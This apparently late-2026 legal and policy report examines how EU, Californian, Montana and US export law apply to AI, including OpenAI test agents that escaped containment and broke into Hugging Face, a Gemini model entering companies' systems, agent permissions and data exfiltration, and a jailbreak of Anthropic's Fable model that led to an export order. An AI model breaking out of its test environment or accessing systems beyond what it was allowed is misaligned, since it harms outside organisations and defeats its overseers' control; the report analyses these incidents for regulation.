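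Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Both companies meant to run experiments, and the people affected had no part in them.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after the Hugging Face break-in. It can now demand information and evaluations, restrict a model's sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its global revenue. It can also fine a provider just for refusing to answer a request, according to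 The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the Commission's first requests to leading developers covered external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also asked whether the summer's break-ins had hit any organisations based in the EU.

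### Whether the AI Act reaches an escaped test

Lawyers who doubt the Commission's power rely on the Act's text. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. Article 2(8) supports this reading. The sentence on real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission either, because OpenAI had not set out to test its agents on Hugging Face.

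A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, accepted part of this, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but that the Act applies if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Under Article 2(8), however, the exclusion ends when a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service, and a model can affect the market without either happening.

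The Commission's better argument rests on duties that providers of the most advanced models already have. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, and the Commission told Soares that these duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. On this view, the violation is the company's poor risk assessment, and the escape is only evidence of it. The argument works best if the model that escaped was a version of one already on sale in the EU. If the company never released the model there, it is hard to see when the duties would have begun.

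The Act's reporting rules offer some support. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report, although it may not require one for future incidents. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a software package repository. If so, the Commission already considers at least some accidents during testing to be within the Act.

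Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts do not agree on what the AI Office can do about a model before its release, since the Act is "product legislation". Gori said the Product Liability Directive raises a related problem, because manufacturers can defend themselves by arguing that they lost control of a product unwillingly. A court would then have to decide whether the company only has to show that it did not want the escape, or also what it did to prevent one.

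By early December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its strongest remedy, ordering a company to withdraw a model from the market, may not suit the case. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can respond that it has fixed the problem or moved on to a different model. Pandit suggested that regulators specify what they could require instead, such as cutting off internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problem.

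### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the same break-in. The suit relies on two old, general bodies of law, neither of which has a research exclusion like the AI Act's. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights a community shares.

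*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company says it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

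If Bonta wins only because OpenAI misled the public about its safety, another company could lawfully run the same experiment by promising less. The nuisance claim is a better test of whether ordinary law covers research accidents, because it concerns the danger itself. It may also be harder to prove, since the agents broke into one company's platform and the state has to show a threat to the public at large. That is presumably why Bonta stresses the risk to critical infrastructure and institutions.

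The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents once, the total would be about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, however. The state's request for orders changing how OpenAI conducts its tests matters much more. A judge who granted them would be supervising AI research case by case, without a statute defining a safe test.

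A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes it to be accessed. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from using the obvious defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

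Even with that excuse barred, the nonprofit presumably still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The nonprofit alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California also has a statute, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, that covers the period before release. Pistillo notes that it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their most advanced models. The AI Act has no such explicit wording, which is why much of the European dispute is about how to interpret it.

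### Purpose, publication, market placement and contact with outsiders

These laws use four different tests, and the Hugging Face break-in comes out differently under each.

| Test | Where it applies | What ends the protection | Likely result for OpenAI's July test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI Act, Article 2(6) | Any aim besides science | Not protected if the work served a product |
| Publication | Directive 189 and US export rules | Classification, secrecy or an accepted restriction | An unpublished model stays under export rules, which do not deal with break-ins |
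| Market placement | AI Act, Article 2(8) | Release, or perhaps internal use | Disputed |
| Contact with outsiders | California's suits; the Commission official's reading of the AI Act | An effect on somebody outside the experiment | Not protected, if the courts accept the argument |

A purpose test suits universities, but companies can easily game it because the same experiment can produce a scientific paper and a better product. Publication is easier to check, and it shows whether foreigners can already get the technology, which is what matters for export control. Market placement gives companies a fairly clear date when the rules start to apply, but it leaves a model uncovered while only its maker has it. The most capable models are often at that stage, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

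Drawing the legal line at contact with outsiders fits the July case best and leaves most research alone, since a model that stays in its test environment harms nobody outside it. But a regulator learns of the contact only after the damage.

EU chemicals law avoids this problem by making containment a condition of the research exemption. Under the REACH Regulation, which Pistillo uses to interpret the AI Act, scientific research is exempt from some of the usual duties only if it involves less than one tonne of a substance a year and takes place "under controlled conditions", with measures to limit people's exposure. A similar rule for AI would protect a test only while the agents had no route to other people's machines. A company that left a route open would lose the protection even before any harm occurred. Someone would still have to check the containment in advance, because a company can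 wrongly believe that its test environment is isolated, as OpenAI did.

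## Rules for AI that controls physical machines

Few laws apply specifically because software controls a physical machine. The closest are product safety laws, most of which are older than modern machine learning. They place duties on the company that sells the finished machine, and these are stricter for machines that could cause worse injuries. The EU's AI Act builds on these laws with a category of "high-risk" AI systems, whose providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records and design for human oversight. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use.

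### High-risk status through a product

Article 6(1) of the AI Act sets two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also be of a kind that normally needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. The Annex I laws cover products including machinery, toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft.

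The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one that either is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or would endanger them if it failed. A provider decides the intended purpose through its manuals and marketing, but has much less control over what happens when the system fails.

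The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples. A vision system that stops a factory robot when somebody walks into its cell counts because it has a safety purpose. A program that times the closing of lift doors may be meant only to save time, but it also counts because a malfunction could injure a passenger. Software that recommends music in a connected toy does not count. The guidelines are not binding. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, the final version was expected by the end of 2026.

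The condition about outside assessment does not always require an outside inspector to examine the system. For some products, EU law lets manufacturers assess their own work if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. According to the European Commission, a system is still high-risk if its manufacturer takes this option.

### Machines that learn

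The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Under it, manufacturers cannot themselves assess safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, even if they follow every standard.

The control system of a self-evolving machine must keep it within its defined task and movement space. It must record data about safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year in case the authorities ask for it. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time. For all machinery, the manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither an operator nor the machine's own learning may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard. A warehouse robot that learns a faster route, for example, must still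 keep the distance from people that the risk assessment requires.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. Many manufacturers train a neural network in the factory and freeze its weights before sale, so it stops learning. If the term covers only machines that keep learning, a frozen network that decides when to stop a robot arm could be exempt from compulsory outside assessment, although it may be just as hard to check.

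Until July 2026, manufacturers of AI-controlled machines expected to follow both the EU's Machinery Regulation and all the duties in the AI Act. An amendment then moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The AI Act still determines whether a system in Section B is high-risk, but the detailed requirements come from the product's own law. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

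The amendment also postponed most of the dates, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving safety functions | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for listed uses, such as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for AI in regulated products, and the AI requirements still to be added to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |
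| AI Act duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Older systems sold to private customers may never have to comply. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the relevant start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant redesigns, even ones that would make the product safer.

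### High-risk status through a listed use

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that make a system high-risk even if it is not part of a regulated product. One such use is as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing on the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that a system falls into this category only if the government has designated the organisation using it as a critical entity, so the same software at an undesignated utility is not covered. A designated organisation does not have to tell its AI supplier about its status, although it can demand compliance in the purchase contract.

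The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show that controlling a machine is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI system to be high-risk. A system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but so is a translation tool that only helps a control centre talk to drivers. Robots that patrol a heating plant drive themselves but are not high-risk, because they only detect problems and can't intervene.

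The Commission is sensible to look at the consequences of failure rather than at the equipment, but this makes classification less predictable. A driver can cause a crash by misunderstanding an instruction or misreading an email, so a test based on consequences could cover even the spelling checkers in a control room, which the Commission presumably does not want to regulate.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

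Montana's *Right to Compute Act*, which the governor signed in April 2025, protects people's ability to own and use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. Any government restriction on that ability must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", which is close to the strictest test American courts apply to limits on speech.

The act places one requirement on AI users. When a "critical artificial intelligence system" wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, the user must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan prepared under federal rules is enough. The duty begins only after the system is deployed, so the user may connect the AI before writing the policy. The act does not require the user to send the policy to an official, and it sets no penalty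 for failing to write one.

The original bill was stricter. It would have required operators to be able to switch off the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Legislators removed that requirement, which was probably the most useful part of the bill, because a policy document does little to help if people cannot take back control of equipment such as a pump.

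The definitions narrow the duty further. The act defines a critical system as one that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one, but it never defines "consequential decision". Similar laws elsewhere usually use the term for decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so opening a valve may not qualify.

The general right may also hinder stronger local rules. If a Montana city required a manual cut-off for AI-controlled water pumps, a company could argue that the rule was not narrowly tailored. The act's list of compelling interests includes requiring a facility to develop a risk management policy, but the act does not mention shutdown. The city could reply that the list only gives examples and that preventing a poisoned water supply is a compelling interest under any reading.

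Legislators in other states have taken up the idea. In Ohio, for example, a 2025 House bill proposed a right to compute, and in New Hampshire, supporters sought a constitutional amendment. These proposals appeal mainly because of the general right, and Montana's experience suggests that the infrastructure duty is the part most likely to be weakened.

### How an automated vehicle gets onto the road

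Approval rules for vehicles are much more demanding. The EU adopted a procedure for fully automated vehicles in 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, but left it to each country to decide where they may drive. In Germany, which passed its own law in 2021, a manufacturer and an operator go through roughly these steps:

1. **Testing.** The developer obtains a permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority to try a prototype on public roads, with a trained person on site to supervise it.
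2. **Safety evidence.** The manufacturer defines the roads, speeds and weather in which the vehicle can drive itself. It must show that the vehicle can handle ordinary traffic, emergencies and its own faults, and that it will stop safely when it cannot continue.
3. **Audit and tests.** The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, audits the manufacturer's safety management, checks whether its simulations are credible and tests the vehicle on a track and on the road.
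4. **Type approval.** If the evidence is good enough, the authority approves the vehicle type, so the manufacturer can build more vehicles to the same design without repeating the process for each.
5. **Permission to operate.** A regional authority approves the particular area where the vehicle will run. The owner must also provide a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and authorise unusual manoeuvres.

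The EU rules suggest a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. Road tests alone can't show before approval that a system meets this target. Even with no deaths, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving to be 95% confident, which is 1,000 vehicles driving day and night for more than three years. The approval authority therefore has to rely heavily on simulations, audits and what happens after launch. Manufacturers must report serious safety problems in service, and the authority can restrict or withdraw its approval.

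A separate United Nations regulation, number 156, covers software updates. The manufacturer needs an approved process for managing updates, and before each one it must work out whether the change could affect anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it could, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. Otherwise, the manufacturer records its reasons and sends out the update. If an update fails to install, the vehicle must return to its previous software version or be put in a safe state.

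The weak point is that the manufacturer first decides which updates need approval. A new map colour is easy to classify, but retraining a neural network to recognise cyclists better may also change how it reacts to pedestrians. A cautious authority would require approval for almost any change to the driving model, but this would delay some updates that would save lives.

The United States has no equivalent federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. California also requires state permits to test and deploy self-driving cars. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and the company later recalled 950 cars to change their software. The permit system let the state stop the cars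 without first winning a lawsuit, although it had not prevented the accident.

### A power-plant operator who always agrees

Suppose a power plant operator asks a chatbot what to do whenever an alarm sounds, and always follows its answer. In practice, the chatbot controls how the plant responds to alarms, but a rule that covers only AI connected to actuators would not apply because the chatbot has no connection to the plant.

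Under the AI Act, human approval should make little difference to whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that a provider cannot avoid high-risk status simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. Its electricity examples are less consistent. The Commission treats a system that detects anomalies in the grid and supports decisions about shutdowns as high-risk, but not one that warns the control centre about a likely outage, because the warning system "only enriches the decision-making options" and a false warning does not itself cause an outage.

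That reasoning assumes that the operator checks the warning. An operator who always agrees with the system will act on a false warning, and may do nothing when the system wrongly reports that all is well.

The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, describes safety components of infrastructure as "not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, this would exclude a chatbot once nobody could run the plant without it, which is when the danger would be greatest. A court might avoid this result by relying on the Act's main definition, which covers any component whose failure endangers people.

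The chatbot's provider may also never have intended it for power plants, and would then have no high-risk duties for that use. Montana's act is clearer but more lenient. It exempts technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in natural language if an acceptable use policy prohibits unlawful content. With such a policy, the chatbot would be exempt no matter how often the operator followed its recommendations.

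Human approval is therefore a poor criterion unless somebody tests whether operators are really checking the machine's output. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to help their overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A good test would be to give operators deliberately wrong advice in a simulator and see whether they notice. Counting how often they agree with the machine would not be enough, because a high rate could just mean that the advice is good. Operators would also need independent instruments and enough time to check the advice, and they must be allowed to refuse it without being punished for lost output.

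### A robot model sold without a robot

Suppose a company sells a model that can control many kinds of robot arm. The model is useless without an arm, but the customer supplies the arm and connects it. A rule that applied only to connecting the model to an arm would put every duty on the customer, who may know little about how the model fails.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends heavily on how the seller describes it. According to DLA Piper (2026), under the draft guidelines a broadly marketed system is in effect presumed to have high-risk purposes unless its provider takes clear and coherent steps to exclude them. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adds that a general disclaimer in the contract is not enough if the advertising promotes the excluded uses. For example, a seller whose videos show the model lifting hospital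 patients could not rely on a line in the terms of service to exclude that use.

A model that steers a robot arm is not automatically high-risk. If a fence and an independent sensor stop the arm whenever someone approaches, a bad movement may break a box but is unlikely to hurt anyone, even though the model fully controls the motor. But if the model itself decides when the arm must stop for people, it performs a safety function, and the Machinery Regulation can treat such software as a regulated product even when a company sells it separately.

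The July 2026 amendment strengthened Article 25 of the AI Act, which requires companies that supply models or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give its provider the information and technical access needed for compliance. But the same amendment moved machinery to Section B, where Article 25 does not apply. Article 25 is also missing from the EU's list of the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation.

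A robot builder may therefore have to prove that its machine is safe while having no right under the AI Act to learn how the model inside it fails. Large customers can insist on such information in a contract, but a small workshop probably can't. The Commission could close this gap when it writes the new machinery requirements, and it has good reason to, because a builder can't properly assess a safety function without knowing how it can fail.

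### A thermostat

A smart thermostat is a simple example of AI that directly controls a machine. It learns when people are at home and switches the heating on and off automatically. A law that covered every AI-controlled actuator would apply to millions of these thermostats.

The AI Act mostly leaves out devices such as thermostats. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a thermostat that only improves comfort and saves energy is not a safety component, because its failure leads to a cold room or a higher bill. It does count as one if its failure could endanger someone's health, and the Commission mentions vulnerable users as a reason to examine the details. For example, a house that stays at 5°C is inconvenient for a healthy adult but can kill a frail person.

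What the device controls also matters. Even if both are designed to save energy, AI that adjusts the heating schedule is usually harmless, while AI that adjusts combustion inside a gas boiler may be a safety component, because a fault could produce carbon monoxide. A mechanical cut-off that shuts the boiler down regardless of the software might take the AI out of that category.

Thermostats also show a limit of judging products individually. One thermostat that switches on at the wrong moment has no noticeable effect on the electricity grid, but a company that can switch a million electric heaters at once controls as much power as a large power station. An assessor who tested only one thermostat would miss this danger, because it comes from the network account that controls all the heaters. The Florence School of Regulation reports complaints that the AI Act's definition of a safety component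 is too narrow and may leave out demand-side management (adjusting customers' electricity use to suit the grid).

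## Rules for AI that can act on networks

An AI agent with permission to send commands to machines can control their motors and valves without having any of its own. For example, if a power company uses an account to switch a million heaters, an agent can use that account just as an engineer can.

The agent's model produces text, such as a command to delete a folder or log in to another computer. Tool software passes the text to the operating system, which runs the command if the account has permission. The operating system does not normally check whether a person or a model wrote the command. If the account can reach the controller of a water pump, the agent can start the pump, using an actuator installed years earlier for another purpose.

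Whether an AI agent can act without human approval usually depends on a setting. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user by default before it runs most commands, but the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions` turns these requests off. A user can turn on this option in seconds, without changing the model or buying anything, so regulators have no occasion to review the change as they do when a car manufacturer applies for type approval.

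Narrowing an AI agent's permissions restricts it less than it appears to. An agent that may only read web pages can still send information out by including it in the address of a page it requests. An agent that can run code can also write tools its owner never supplied, so a law that listed risky tools, such as email or payment software, would be easy to get around. The people in charge of an agent may also be wrong about what it can reach, as OpenAI was when its test agents left their isolated environment in July 2026.

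A rule triggered by any network connection would cover almost every AI system, since people use chatbots over the internet. Legislators need a narrower trigger, and the closest precedent is a set of export controls on spyware.

### Export controls on intrusion software

In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab linked FinFisher, spyware from the Anglo-German company Gamma, to attacks on Bahraini activists. They also linked software from the Italian company Hacking Team to attacks on a Moroccan news site and a dissident in the United Arab Emirates. Export control lists had no entry for this kind of product.

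In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which supplier states agree on common control lists, added controls related to "intrusion software". It defines this as software specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's defences. The software must also take data, change data, or make a program run instructions from outside.

The 2013 text covered systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. In export law, "technology" means the information needed to develop, make or use something. The drafters left intrusion software off the list because it ends up on victims' devices. If it were listed, a journalist who flew abroad with an infected phone could become an exporter. They meant to control the console that a spyware company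 sells to a police force, which officers use to infect phones and send them commands.

Security researchers objected that the definition also covered their work. Researchers often show that a flaw is real by writing a short program that exploits it, and such a program is designed to defeat a device's defences. The entry on technology caused the most trouble, because an explanation of how to exploit a flaw is also information for developing intrusion software. A researcher in Texas who privately warned a software company in Germany about a flaw might need a licence. Publishing the flaw would avoid the need for a licence, since published information is exempt, but it would also alert attackers before the company could fix the flaw.

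BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, proposed a strict version of the controls in May 2015. Google replied that it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, to cover its emails, bug reports and conversations about flaws. Later that year HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Japan because of the legal complications. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and the United States reopened negotiations with its Wassenaar partners.

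In December 2017 the partners narrowed the text. They replaced "operation" with "command and control", which better describes the spyware console, and exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.

BIS published its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule has a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send listed items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover Iran, North Korea and a few other destinations, or most government buyers in countries such as China and Russia. It is also unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a computer system without the system owner's authorisation. This condition distinguishes a security firm that attacks a bank's network at the bank's request from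 an intruder who may use the same software.

It is hard to tell how much spyware the controls have stopped. Exporting governments decide which sales to license, and they can approve sales to governments that misuse the software. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and withdrew it the following year. Israel is not a member of the arrangement but largely follows its lists, and its defence ministry licensed sales of NSO Group's Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists.

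The 2013 wording mentions systems that "generate" intrusion software, which some AI models can now do. A company that trained a model solely to write attack programs would probably need to check whether these entries apply. A general-purpose model probably falls outside them, even if it writes such programs better than any listed product, because nobody specially designed it for that purpose.

### The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights

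BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule mostly concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the US control list, covering the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights almost anywhere, with an exception for firms from the United States and certain allies.

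The entry excluded published weights, however powerful the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes this to the fact that a file cannot be contained once it is published. BIS also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the threshold for control would have risen as open models improved. That made sense for non-proliferation, but a developer could also avoid the control by publishing its model's weights.

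The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It did not formally remove the entry for model weights until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore still had a control on weights on paper in June 2026, when the government moved against two of Anthropic's models. The government did not use that control, which would have been a poor fit because it dealt with copies of weights and Anthropic's customers never receive a copy.

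### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and block dangerous ones. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

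Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

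At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. BIS can use such a letter to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had sent these letters fairly regularly to companies exporting semiconductors to China, usually about specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

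Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The licence requirement covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement was to last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

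The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Fable's users lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. The letter did not mention Fable, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the requirement for both models, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The public regained access to Fable the next day.

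Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier. The company says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration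 so that the government could first strengthen its defences.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the order, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also obtained one program showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same program, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

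Outsiders broadly agreed with that result, in which Anthropic had an obvious interest. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar text for the United States, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also found that the abilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

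The two sides disagreed partly because Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, while officials worried about the model behind the safeguards. Anthropic itself says the model is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks would soon follow.

Even so, the evidence for the order looks thin. Anthropic says no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also says the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department shut down a product that its own experts considered well protected. Officials may have had other reasons. One single-source report suggested that a Chinese-linked group had gained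 access to Mythos, but Anthropic says the government never raised this.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies a choice between two principles behind the dispute. A government could control only models that add to what an adversary can already do, or it could control any model with a dangerous ability. The first approach avoids burdening domestic firms needlessly, but it requires officials to have current knowledge of every rival model. The second is easier to administer and less likely to come too late, but it could apply to nearly every advanced model. The official who spoke to Axios defended the order on the narrower principle, saying that only Mythos exceeded the bar. But the published evidence concerns abilities that weaker models share, so it would justify the order only under the broader principle.

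### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

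Neither section fits the licence requirement well. The law firm accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, unprecedented. A Canadian lawyer drafting contracts in Toronto is far from what section 744.22 describes. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice procedures that section 4817 requires.

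Beyond these problems with the order's scope and procedure, there is a more basic dispute about whether someone who types a question and reads the answer has received an export.

US export law covers two main ways a model could reach a foreigner. A company can send an item out of the country, or it can release controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law calls the second a deemed export and treats it as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence.

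The government's first difficulty is the word "release." Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release unless the technology is actually revealed. Fable's users send prompts and get replies but never see the weights, architecture or source code, much as a passenger uses an aircraft engine without learning how to build one.

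Anthropic's employees are in a different position because some of them work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, but notes that an order covering only weights would mostly restrict the company's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.

The government's case is harder to make because the deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An expert can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source, but BIS does not treat that possibility as a release. Harvard Law Review argues that a user who can only question a model likewise should not count as receiving its technology. The object-code exception applies only inside the United States, however. Sending object code abroad is an ordinary export, so for a user in Toronto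 the question is whether any part of the model has left the country.

The government's best reply is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Someone who asks a model a huge number of questions can use the answers to give a rival model some of the same abilities, without obtaining the weights. Anthropic has itself often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, giving someone access to it starts to look like transferring it to them.

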